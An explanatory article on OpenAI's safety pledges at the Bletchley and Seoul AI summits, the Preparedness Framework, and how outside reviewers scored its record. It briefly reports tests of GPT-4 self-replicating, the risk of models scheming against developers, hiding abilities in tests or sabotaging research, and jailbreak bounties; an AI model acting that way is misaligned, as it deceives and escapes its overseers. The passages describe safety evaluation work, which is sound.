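# OpenAI's safety pledges at the Bletchley and Seoul AI summits

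## What did OpenAI tell the Bletchley summit in October 2023?

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, has made two sets of voluntary safety pledges for international AI summits. It gave the first to the British government in October 2023 for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and added the second in May 2024 for the AI Seoul Summit in South Korea. Both deal with severe risks from frontier AI. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing models. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the obvious example in late 2023.

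Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the Bletchley summit in June 2023, and it took place on 1 and 2 November. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, he wanted the UK to be "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation". In a speech shortly before the summit, he said that only the people building frontier models were testing them, and that even they did not fully understand the technology.

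### The government's request

In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta had done so by 27 October, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. A seventh company, Inflection, joined late. The UK Government asked each company to cover nine areas, including how it tests models and controls training data.

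On the same day, the government released a companion paper setting out 42 practices under the nine headings. Under "responsible capability scaling", for instance, it suggested that companies set risk thresholds in advance, precisely enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. It also suggested that companies prepare to pause if a model reached a threshold before the agreed safeguards were ready. The practices were not compulsory, and the government described the paper as a "potential menu" and left each company to judge what applied to it.

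Six of the nine areas were already covered by the White House commitments, eight voluntary pledges on safety, security and trust that OpenAI and other companies made to the US government in July 2023. The new areas were capability scaling, misuse monitoring and training data controls.

### A progress report with some promises in it

OpenAI presented its answer, *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (2023), as an update on the July commitments, so most of it describes what the company had done or was doing. *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (OpenAI, 2025) later gave the document a firmer status by reporting progress on "voluntary commitments" from both Bletchley and Seoul. Anyone who wants to hold OpenAI to its Bletchley commitments has to separate the promises from the description.

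The table does that for all nine areas. In it, red teaming means testing in which people or programs try to make a model do harm. A system card is the report OpenAI publishes with a model, describing its tests, limits and safeguards. A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone who copies them has a copy of the model.

| Area | Done or in place by October 2023 | Only planned |
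|---|---|---|
| Responsible capability scaling | A board, shared with Microsoft, that approves releases | A policy on testing for catastrophic risks and responding to them |
| Evaluations and red teaming | Outside experts tested GPT-4 and the image generator DALL·E 3 | A network of outside red teamers, with applications open |
| Reporting | Four system cards, two of them since July | Nothing specific |
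| Security | Outside audits and break-in tests; only OpenAI and Microsoft hold the weights of the strongest models | More investment |
| Vulnerability reports | Rewards of $200 to $20,000 for people who report security flaws | A confidential channel for AI companies to warn each other of dangerous capabilities |
| Identifying AI-made material | A detector for DALL·E 3 images, in internal trials | Wide use of some labelling or detection method |
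| Research on risks | Two new teams, Superalignment and Preparedness | A way to control superintelligent AI within four years |
| Misuse | Investigation of abuse after release | Larger operations and faster responses |
| Training data | Content filters; ways for websites and image creators to opt out | Nothing specific |

The four-year research goal is the only item in the document with a deadline. OpenAI gave no date for the risk policy, the warning channel or the labelling of images.

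### The risk policy

The government's request on capability scaling was the most demanding of the nine, and OpenAI answered it largely with a policy it had yet to write, the Risk-Informed Development Policy. The policy would explain how OpenAI tests and monitors frontier models, what protective actions it can take, and who is accountable for decisions during development. OpenAI planned to track cybersecurity, persuasion, chemical and biological threats, and autonomy, which here means mainly a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help. Elsewhere in the document, it added nuclear and radiological threats to the chemical and biological category. In a companion announcement, OpenAI assigned the Preparedness team, led by Aleksander Madry, to write and maintain the policy.

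OpenAI's answer contained no thresholds, so an outsider could not tell from it which test results would make the company delay a model or stop training one.

OpenAI already had a Deployment Safety Board, which it shared with Microsoft, its partner and supplier of computing power. Neither company could release a model above a certain level of capability without the board's approval, though OpenAI did not state the level. OpenAI acknowledged that the board ruled only on releases and had no say in whether to train a model. It called GPT-4 the first model eligible for review. Microsoft, in its own answer to the British request, wrote that the two companies had set up the process in 2021 and had applied it to "several frontier models, including GPT-4". Both statements can be true if other models went through the process after GPT-4, but OpenAI named only GPT-4.

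### The policy's name, and a later change to the text

OpenAI explained why it would not use the name "responsible scaling policy". The evaluation group ARC Evals, now called METR, had set out the idea a month earlier in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). A company with such a policy states which AI capabilities it can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would stop releasing or scaling up models until those protections improve. For example, if a model could help someone develop biological weapons, the company could keep offering the model only if it could prevent harmful use and keep terrorists from stealing the weights.

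Scaling means training larger models with more data and computing power. OpenAI objected that a model's abilities can jump without much increase in scale, for instance because someone finds a better algorithm, and it wanted a policy that applied however the jump came about. This is a fair complaint about the word "scaling", but it has less force against the idea of a responsible scaling policy, since ARC Evals had tied its conditions to what a model can do. Others disliked the name for a different reason. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, quoted Oliver Habryka, another critic of the AI companies, who objected that the phrase assumes scaling can be responsible and that a company should continue it by default.

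OpenAI's document originally called the policy a "Risk-Informed Development Policy" (RDP), but the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, now uses "Preparedness Framework" throughout. On the eve of the summit, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, quoted OpenAI's sentence with the original name in MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*. Mowshowitz quoted other passages that use the abbreviation RDP. All these passages match the archived copy except for the name. Microsoft's answer and OpenAI's companion announcement still use the old term.

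So OpenAI changed the page after the summit, though the exact date is uncertain. The edit probably came no earlier than 18 December 2023, when OpenAI published the first version of the policy, under its new name. AGORA collected its copy of the answer from Microsoft (2023) on 6 October 2024. If it collected OpenAI's at about the same time, OpenAI probably made the edit between those two dates. The archived copy still bears the date 26 October 2023 and has no notice of a change. AGORA warns that its copies may omit footnotes and similar material, so OpenAI's own page may have a notice.

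The edit looks routine, and it changed no promises in the passages that can be compared. However, because of the edit, the archived text shows OpenAI defending a name in October that it didn't give the policy until later.

### The Superalignment team

OpenAI made its boldest promise under the heading of research. Companies train models to behave partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and the model learns to favour the kind they prefer. OpenAI wrote that this would fail for superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, because people could not reliably judge what such a system was doing. Its Superalignment team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, was to solve the problem within four years. OpenAI planned to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability, then run it with large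 amounts of computing power to work on the problem.

OpenAI planned to set aside 20% of the computing power it had secured by June 2023 for this work. It did not disclose the total, so nobody outside the company could work out how much the team was due. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024.

### What the testers found in GPT-4

The document's most detailed evidence comes from tests OpenAI arranged before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023. To test weapons risks, red teamers put a set of questions to both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. Research was faster with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours, and no less accurate. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 alone was not enough to let someone build a weapon. It saw the danger in the model's ability to gather public but hard-to-find information and explain it to a non-expert. The company did not say how many people took part or how many questions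 they asked, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

Outside experts who tested GPT-4's hacking abilities found that it could explain some software flaws if the code was short enough for the model to take in at once. It was poor at writing attacks to exploit them. It also struggled to pick targets for fraudulent emails, but it wrote convincing emails when the testers supplied background on the victim. OpenAI responded by training the model to refuse malicious requests and by expanding its monitoring.

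The Alignment Research Center, then the parent of ARC Evals, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. It could not do so in preliminary experiments, and the testers judged it unlikely to succeed. They tested early versions of the model, so the result is weaker evidence about the version released to the public.

All of this work on GPT-4 came before the July commitments that OpenAI was reporting on. The new testing was on DALL·E 3. Red teamers checked whether it would produce pictures or diagrams that would help someone make or obtain weapons. They found minimal risk because the images were often inaccurate, the model refused some requests, and an attacker would still need materials.

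### The thinner answers

OpenAI's statements about system cards were easy to verify, because anyone can see whether a card exists. It had published cards for DALL·E 2 and GPT-4 before July, and had since published them for DALL·E 3 and GPT-4's ability to interpret images. Its statements on security were harder for outsiders to verify, though it offered audit reports to customers and other interested parties.

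OpenAI had not yet chosen a method for labelling AI-made material. It was considering watermarks, detectors and information attached to the file, and its plans covered images and audio but not text.

OpenAI's answer on training data only partly addressed the government's request. The government wanted companies to find and remove data likely to give models dangerous capabilities, and to let outsiders audit what remained. OpenAI wrote that most of its data came from the open internet, with the rest from licences, users and its own trainers. It said it filtered out material such as hate speech, adult content, spam and sites that collect personal information. It did not mention filtering out material on weapons or hacking, or allowing outside audits.

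### How the first reviewers marked it

Within days, a group organised through the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge had scored the six answers against the government's 42 practices. *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, reports that fifteen people took part and at least two checked each score. A company got 2 points for meeting a practice, 1 for perhaps meeting it and 0 for failing to, for a maximum of 84.

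OpenAI scored 74%, or about 62 points. Anthropic led with 82% (69 points), followed by Google DeepMind and Microsoft at 75% (63 points each), while Amazon scored 58% and Meta 48%. OpenAI trailed Google DeepMind and Microsoft by one point, the difference between a "maybe" and a "yes" on one of the 42 practices, which is too little to support a ranking. A total of 62 could come from 31 clear passes and 11 failures, or from as few as 20 clear passes and 22 maybes, so a score of 74% does not mean that OpenAI met 74% of the practices.

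OpenAI lost most of its points on capability scaling because it had not yet published its risk policy. The reviewers noted that the company had not said whether the policy would include preset thresholds, extra safeguards at each one, or preparations to pause. Microsoft lost points there too, for referring to OpenAI's unfinished policy. The reviewers rated OpenAI's security slightly below that of other companies. They rated its safety research as excellent, but all six companies met the practice of conducting safety research, which the reviewers suspected the government had worded too loosely.

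An exercise like this measures how well a written answer fits a checklist. Anthropic lost most of its points on data, apparently because it thought the question was only about its users' data. Mowshowitz thought that marking one answer at a time underrated OpenAI, whose policies he ranked a clear second, behind Anthropic's. He gave the company credit for spending more than six months evaluating and adjusting GPT-4 before release. But he thought its promised risk policy "does not commit them to anything", since it had no numbers and did not specify which conditions would trigger which actions.

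Soares also put OpenAI second, close behind Anthropic. Matthew Gray, who worked on the assessment with him, had read the answers more closely and called the two companies about equal. Gray thought OpenAI's four-year plan for superintelligence was "wildly unrealistic", but he valued it as a falsifiable prediction, which the other companies had not offered. Despite his ranking, Soares, who wants an indefinite halt to progress towards AI smarter than humans, thought none of the policies came close to adequate and would have given every company an F.

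Their more lasting objection was to the exercise itself. Soares argued that what companies write for governments matters far less than how they behave, and proposed that independent actuaries estimate the risk each company creates. Gray often found little in the answers to evaluate. For example, OpenAI offered at most $20,000 for a reported security flaw and another company offered at most $15,000, but Gray could not say whether the difference mattered. Gray wrote that judging the companies properly would require looking at their track records and at what they said elsewhere.

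## What did OpenAI promise at the Seoul summit in May 2024?

South Korea and the UK co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. OpenAI made its promises on the first day, in two texts. One was its own safety update, which listed ten of its practices. The other was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul Commitments, which the two governments announced on behalf of OpenAI and 15 other organisations.

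### The ten practices

OpenAI (2024) presented the list as things it already did and was working to improve:

1. Testing models before release, inside and outside the company. More than 70 outside experts helped to assess GPT-4o, its newest model.
2. Research on making models safer, including their resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards.
3. Monitoring for abuse and publishing some of the findings, such as a joint report with Microsoft on misuse by state-backed groups.
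4. Safety measures at every stage of a model's life, from the training data onwards.
5. Protecting children, including reporting child sexual abuse material that users try to upload.
6. Protecting elections, for instance by pointing ChatGPT users to official voting information.
7. Studying the effects of AI on society, including on jobs and propaganda.
8. Security, including limits on who can reach training systems and important algorithms.
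9. Working with governments on policy and on trials of outside checks.
10. A set procedure for safety decisions. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI staff, reviews reports on a model's capabilities and makes recommendations. The company's leaders decide, and the board oversees them.

Almost all of this describes existing work. Only the first item includes a rule about what OpenAI would refuse to do. The company wrote that it would not release a new model that went above "Medium" risk until safeguards had brought the post-mitigation score back to Medium.

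The levels come from the Preparedness Framework, the risk policy that OpenAI had promised at Bletchley. As Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) explained, OpenAI scores a model as low, medium, high or critical in each category of risk, once before it adds safeguards and once after. It can therefore release a model with a dangerous ability if it judges that its safeguards contain the danger. For example, OpenAI can't release a model that scores high on cybersecurity without safeguards, but it can train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor its users more closely and score it again. If the second score is medium, OpenAI can release the model.

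Under the framework, OpenAI would also stop developing a model if it could not bring the risk below Critical. OpenAI restated both rules in February 2025, but the Seoul update includes only the release rule. Neither rule was new in May 2024. OpenAI defined the risk levels, scored its own models and decided when the safeguards were good enough. Outsiders could see whether it had released a model with a published score above Medium, but they could not easily check the score.

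At the end of the update, OpenAI wrote that as it moved towards its next frontier model, it would need to make its security "ultimately" resilient to sophisticated attacks by states. It would also need to add "additional time for safety testing before major launches". It planned to share more on these changes "in the coming weeks".

These statements are weaker than the release rule. The security goal has no date, only the word "ultimately". OpenAI did not say how much time it already spent on safety tests, so readers could not tell how large an increase the additional time would be. Only the plan to share more within weeks has anything like a deadline.

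### What had gone since October

The ten practices mention neither the Superalignment team, which the company disbanded that month, nor the Deployment Safety Board. Both were prominent in OpenAI's Bletchley document.

The Seoul update does not mention the joint board with Microsoft. OpenAI said in October that the board gave Microsoft a say over releases of the most capable models. The update describes an internal group that advises OpenAI's leaders, who make the final decision. On paper, that is a weaker check, because it involves no second company and the group has no veto. But OpenAI did not say that it had abolished the joint board, and the two could have coexisted. The update also leaves out the planned warning channel between AI companies.

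### What the Seoul Commitments cover

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) names 16 organisations. Nine are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Jackson (2024), in *AI Seoul Summit*, lists the others by country as Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), and Zhipu.ai (China). According to Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit, but only Zhipu.ai signed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts four more companies that had joined by December 2025.

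Each organisation promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The companies made their commitments in eight numbered paragraphs, grouped under three outcomes.

The first outcome is managing risk. Companies will assess each model's risks throughout its life, including before deployment (paragraph I). They will set thresholds for intolerable risk and monitor how close their models are to reaching them (II). They will explain how safeguards will keep risks within those thresholds (III) and set out what they will do if a model reaches one (IV). They will also keep investing in their ability to do this (V).

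The second outcome is accountability. Companies will adhere to the first five paragraphs and assign people and resources to the work (VI). The third outcome is transparency. Companies will make public how they are carrying out the commitments (VII) and explain what part outsiders play in assessing their risks, their framework and their compliance with it (VIII).

The companies also affirmed a list of current best practices:

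- internal and external red teaming
- work towards sharing information
- protection of unreleased model weights
- incentives for outsiders to report flaws
- ways for users to recognise AI-made audio and images
- public reports on what models can and cannot do
- research on risks to society
- use of AI on the world's greatest challenges

This list follows the eight White House commitments almost item by item, so OpenAI had already pledged all of it in July 2023. It had also published a safety framework, so the Paris deadline was easier for it than for a company starting from nothing, but it still had to show how the framework met the eight paragraphs.

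### Thresholds and the promise to stop

Under Paragraph II, companies should set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The law firm Freshfields, summarising the text that week, took this to mean deemed intolerable by the company itself. That is the natural reading, because companies should seek advice from "trusted actors" but make the choice themselves. They should also explain how they chose their thresholds and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk.

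A company can define a threshold by capability, such as whether a model can help a novice make a known biological weapon, or by estimated risk, such as the yearly chance that a model contributes to a disaster of a given size. Companies have mostly chosen capabilities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), written soon after the summit, warned that it was unclear whether such thresholds keep risk to an acceptable level. Vague wording adds to the problem. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) argues that "meaningful uplift", a phrase for the help a model might give to someone making a biological weapon, lacks the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. Under the Seoul text, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, so a critic could fairly argue that a very vague threshold fails to meet the commitment.

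At the Seoul summit, 27 countries and the European Union announced that they would work on shared risk thresholds before the Paris summit. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described this as a sign that regulators were willing to challenge the limits companies set for themselves. But according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), no authoritative and universally accepted set had appeared by January 2026. Without shared thresholds, outsiders have to judge a company largely against those it wrote itself.

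Paragraph IV is the strongest part of the Seoul Commitments. If a model reaches a threshold, the company's process must bar further development and deployment unless the company judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep the risk below it. This goes further than the release rule in OpenAI's ten practices because it also covers development.

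Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, summed up the companies' task as setting thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release a model, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported. Her summary is simpler than the text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that under company frameworks, developers usually test what a model can do, then add safeguards and analyse the remaining risk. Monitoring users does not remove an ability from a model, so a model may still be past a capability threshold after the company adds safeguards, and the company can release it if it concludes that the remaining risk is low enough. Paragraph IV therefore rules out releasing a model that the company itself considers too dangerous, but offers much less protection if the company is wrong about its safeguards.

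### How much the wording allows

The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times in the eight paragraphs. It lets companies decide whether to assess risks before and during training, whether to consider the results of outside evaluations, whether to consult their governments about thresholds, and whether to give those governments details they keep from the public. It does not apply to risk assessment before deployment, so a company that released a frontier model without first assessing its severe risks would clearly break paragraph I.

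Under Paragraph VIII, companies must explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved. A company could therefore comply by saying that no outsiders had any role, but not by leaving the subject out.

Computer Weekly pointed out at the time that the promise of public transparency was limited. Under paragraph VII, a company can withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The company itself weighs commercial sensitivity against that benefit, and cannot rely on sensitivity alone. OpenAI could probably defend keeping much of its security work and test methods secret. The promise to publish a framework has no such exception. Companies should also share withheld information with "trusted actors", whom the text does not define.

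The clause on change gives companies the most leeway. Under it, their approaches to meeting the three outcomes "may evolve in the future" because the science is still developing. The clause covers the approaches detailed in all eight paragraphs, so it arguably lets a company loosen its thresholds, or even its promise to stop, as long as it still manages risk effectively. It requires no notice period or outside consent, so a company could raise a threshold shortly before one of its models reached it. But the company must announce the change publicly and give its reasons.

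OpenAI welcomed this flexibility. Anna Makanju, its vice president of global affairs, wrote in the UK government's press release announcing the commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, that the company was "particularly glad" to endorse the emphasis on refining approaches alongside the science. Some flexibility is reasonable, since a threshold based on a poor understanding of the risk may need correcting. But a company under commercial pressure can use the same clause to make its own rules easier to meet.

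### No one to enforce it

The Seoul Commitments are voluntary. They give no one the power to inspect a company, rule that a model has crossed a threshold or impose a penalty.

Supporters knew this and still thought the commitments useful. In the government's press release, Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected them to speed up shared standards and help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. Beth Barnes of METR welcomed the agreement to set "red lines" for dangerous AI development. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist leading an international report on AI safety, was pleased that companies had committed to halt models that posed extreme risks, but wrote that regulation would "obviously" have to follow. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, saw the commitments as a foundation for national laws.

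Critics wanted regulation first. Fran Bennett, interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI, objected to companies deciding what was dangerous and what to do about it. In Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review*, her colleague Matt Davies said companies in a voluntary system have all the leverage because they can "simply decide to walk away". He compared AI with medicines, where regulators can keep a product off the market and have never let drug companies set the terms. Jamie Moles of the security firm ExtraHop called it "a complete contradiction" for OpenAI to make such promises just after disbanding its team on long-term risks. When asked when it would push for mandatory rules, the British government said the agreements "speak for themselves" and gave no date.

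Alex Hern, in The Guardian's *TechScape* (2024), went further and doubted that any of the summit's agreements had enough detail to show whether someone was trying to follow them. That is too sweeping for the Seoul Commitments, since anyone can see whether a company has published a framework and whether it has thresholds. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, made a more precise criticism in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*. He judged the text close to the best available, short of every company adopting a specific policy. But he noted that it did not settle where the thresholds should be or whether the safeguards were sufficient, which he considered crucial but hard to write into a commitment. He regretted that it did not mention companies' internal use of their models, or scheming, in which an AI system deceives its developers in pursuit of its own goals.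 He also worried that few people read these policies closely enough to notice an empty one.

### Promises that outsiders can check

The table lists the main promises from both summits that outsiders could check, at least in principle. OpenAI phrased several of its own promises as plans or goals. The table omits the statement about state attackers because it has no date and outsiders have no practical way to test it.

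| Summit | Wording | Date or condition | What would count as keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | A risk policy that "will detail our approach" to testing and monitoring models | None | Publishing a policy that covers tests, protective actions and who is accountable |
| Bletchley | "dedicate 20% of the compute we had secured by June 2023" to Superalignment | None | Figures from OpenAI showing the total and the amount the team received |
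| Bletchley | A goal to solve the control of superintelligence "within four years" | Mid-2027, counting from the team's launch in July 2023 | A published method that other researchers can test |
| Bletchley | Labelling of AI-made material, "deploying it broadly across our new frontier systems" | Once OpenAI has developed a method | New image and audio systems that come with a working label or detector |
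| Bletchley | A system card "for new AI systems that we deploy" | Each new system | A card covering tests and limits, available by the time of release |
| Seoul, safety update | No release above "Medium" until safeguards lower the score | Each new model | No released model with a post-mitigation score of High or Critical |
| Seoul, safety update | "additional time for safety testing before major launches" | Major launches, from the next frontier model | Longer testing periods than for earlier models |
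| Seoul, safety update | "share more on these evolving practices in the coming weeks" | Summer 2024, on a generous reading | A publication with new details on security and testing time |
| Seoul Commitments | "publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks" | Paris summit, February 2025 | A public framework with thresholds, the reasons for them, examples and the role of outsiders |
| Seoul Commitments | "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" | If safeguards cannot keep risk below a threshold | Halting the model, with enough published evidence to show why |
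| Seoul Commitments | Transparency about changes, "including their reasons, through public updates" | Whenever the company's approach changes | A public notice that identifies each change and explains it |

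## Which promises did OpenAI keep, and how have outsiders scored it?

In December 2023, OpenAI published the risk policy it had promised at Bletchley, so it already had a safety framework when the Seoul deadline for one was set. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six other companies that had committed to publish a framework and had not, including Mistral AI and Inflection AI.

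OpenAI's record on its other promises is more mixed.

### OpenAI's own account

Shortly before the Paris summit in February 2025, OpenAI published a seven-page update on its Bletchley and Seoul commitments. Most of it lists things the company had published, joined or funded. It also describes the board's Safety and Security Committee, announced in May 2024, which can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved. On paper, that is a stronger check than the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI also said it would revise the Preparedness Framework later that year, and did so in April.

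But OpenAI's update did not mention the Superalignment team, the computing power the company had promised the team, or the four-year goal. It also did not report on the extra testing time OpenAI had promised in Seoul or the release board OpenAI had shared with Microsoft.

OpenAI partly kept its promise to "share more" within weeks of the Seoul summit. In June 2024 it described the security of its research supercomputers in general terms, but did not add details on testing time.

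AI companies eventually set up the shared warning channel that OpenAI had planned at Bletchley. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum announced in February 2026 that members had shared such information, but did not disclose which ones or what they had shared.

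### The end of Superalignment

Both leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team left in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team that month. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote on X that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do.

Later that month, Fortune cited about half a dozen unnamed people who knew the team's work, and reported that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20% of computing power and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. Their account fits Leike's complaint, and the Paris update contains no figures that contradict it. OpenAI probably broke this promise, though only its internal records could show that for certain.

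The deadline for the four-year goal is mid-2027. OpenAI still has alignment researchers, but it closed the team that was supposed to meet that deadline.

### More time for testing

In its Seoul update, OpenAI promised additional time for safety testing before major launches. But in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside testers had recently had only days to assess some models, compared with months for earlier ones. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation. That could explain why testing took less time, but it does not fulfil the promise of additional time.

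In its survey answers for the 2026 index, OpenAI said the longest continuous access it had given an outside tester before a release was between two and three weeks. This is hard to compare with the six months or more it spent evaluating and adjusting GPT-4, because that period included OpenAI's own work. By comparison, the White House has been developing a voluntary scheme under which the government could test advanced models for up to 30 days before release, according to PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models*.

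The available evidence suggests that OpenAI did not keep this promise. To show otherwise, it would have to publish the testing periods for successive models.

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its own staff were already using the model widely before outside testers finished. If a model could sabotage research or steal data, it might do so inside the company before any outsider had finished checking it.

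### Outside and government testers

OpenAI did better on outside testing. In August 2024 it announced an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute for joint research and testing, which also involved the institute's British counterpart. The two government bodies tested o1-preview and o1, which OpenAI released later that year. CyberScoop reported that British testers worked on the safeguards in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent between May and August 2025, focusing on biological misuse.

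For GPT-5.5, released in 2026, OpenAI used government institutes and several private groups as testers. The most extensive access it gave included versions of models without the training that makes them refuse harmful requests, which lets testers measure abilities that refusals would otherwise hide. OpenAI also showed the British institute unpublished details of the systems that monitor users' requests.

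These testers were not fully independent. OpenAI offers to pay all of them, although some decline and no payment depends on the results. Testers need OpenAI's approval to publish pre-release findings, and OpenAI makes the final decision on what goes into a system card. After release, they can test the public model and publish their findings without approval.

None of this is an audit of OpenAI's own tests. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence that any of the nine companies it assessed had hired outsiders to verify the internal safety evaluations of their flagship models.

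### System cards and labels

OpenAI has published many system cards since Bletchley, but not always on time. It released GPT-4o in May 2024 and published the card in August. Deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, had launched but still had no card when OpenAI wrote the Paris update. OpenAI promised one "before we expand access" and published it later that month.

OpenAI published no separate system card for GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. It told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so did not need one. The Bletchley wording, "new AI systems that we deploy", has no such exception, but the document as a whole was about frontier risk, so OpenAI's reading is defensible. The late card for GPT-4o is a clearer lapse, because OpenAI counted that model among its new frontier systems.

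OpenAI has done better on its promise to label AI-made material. By February 2025 it was attaching information about a file's origin to all DALL·E 3 images and Sora videos, using the C2PA industry standard. It had also added an audio watermark to Voice Engine, its tool for imitating voices, which it had not yet released widely. OpenAI described the file information as a signal of trust when "non-adversarial users" keep it. Someone who wants to deceive people can remove it, so it is more useful for confirming honest images than for catching fakes.

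### Reporting flaws and incidents

Companies promised at both summits to encourage outsiders to report flaws. In February 2024 a researcher sent test reports through the reporting channels of companies that had made such commitments. OpenAI scored 12 out of 20, while Google and NVIDIA scored 20. The test was not demanding, since a company could have scored 17 by listing a contact email address and answering queries.

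OpenAI's older reward scheme had a larger gap. It excluded problems with the models themselves, such as jailbreaks, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. A researcher could earn money for finding a security flaw in OpenAI's website but not for getting ChatGPT to give dangerous instructions.

OpenAI has since narrowed that gap. LLMBase's *OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty Program Targets AI Abuse and Agentic Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a program, launched by March 2026, that covers misuse and attacks on AI agents. From April to June 2026, OpenAI also offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single jailbreak that made GPT-5.5 answer all five of the company's test questions on biological risks. Participants had to be invited or have an application accepted, and they had to keep their findings confidential.

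A reward scheme does not oblige a company to fix the problems people find. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that AI companies listen to reports but dispute their severity, set their own timetables and do not guarantee any action. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many of these companies, so he has better access than most.

In its survey answers for the 2026 index, OpenAI said it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. Yet OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it complies with Californian and European law, describes a process for reporting incidents to the authorities by the legal deadlines, generally 15 days for a critical safety incident in California. The two statements may be consistent if OpenAI took the survey to be asking about duties beyond the law. The Seoul Commitments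 do not require companies to report incidents, so OpenAI did not break a summit promise either way.

### Four scorecards

OpenAI's best result comes from a study of the White House commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored 16 companies on them. A company earned a point only if it had published enough evidence itself by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

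OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83.3%, just ahead of Anthropic with 80%. The average was about 53%. (The paper's results section gives 53.3%, its abstract 54% and the journal's web page 52%.) OpenAI missed points for:

- a programme to detect threats from insiders
- reporting its model's limitations
- reporting the uses its model is suited to
- giving its trust and safety teams, which deal with abuse, enough resources or authority
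- helping citizens understand AI

The study largely overlaps with the Seoul list of best practices, but it does not cover the central Seoul promises on thresholds and halting dangerous models.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the 16 original signatories on how well they had kept the Seoul Commitments. It found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part, and it gave six an F. Anthropic got the top grade, a B-, so OpenAI got a B- or lower. The group credited OpenAI with addressing serious risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, but found its risk thresholds vague and incomplete, as it did every other company's.

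Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, were stricter. They scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. OpenAI came second with 33%, one point behind Anthropic, and G42 came third with 24%.

| Part of the framework | OpenAI | Median | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
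| Identifying risks | 32% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 28% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) |
| Reducing risks | 38% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) |
| Governance | 35% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) |

OpenAI did well at naming the risks it tracks. For instance, it divides the dangers of autonomous AI into several kinds, such as a model copying itself or hiding its abilities during tests. It did less well at explaining why it leaves out other risks. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept.

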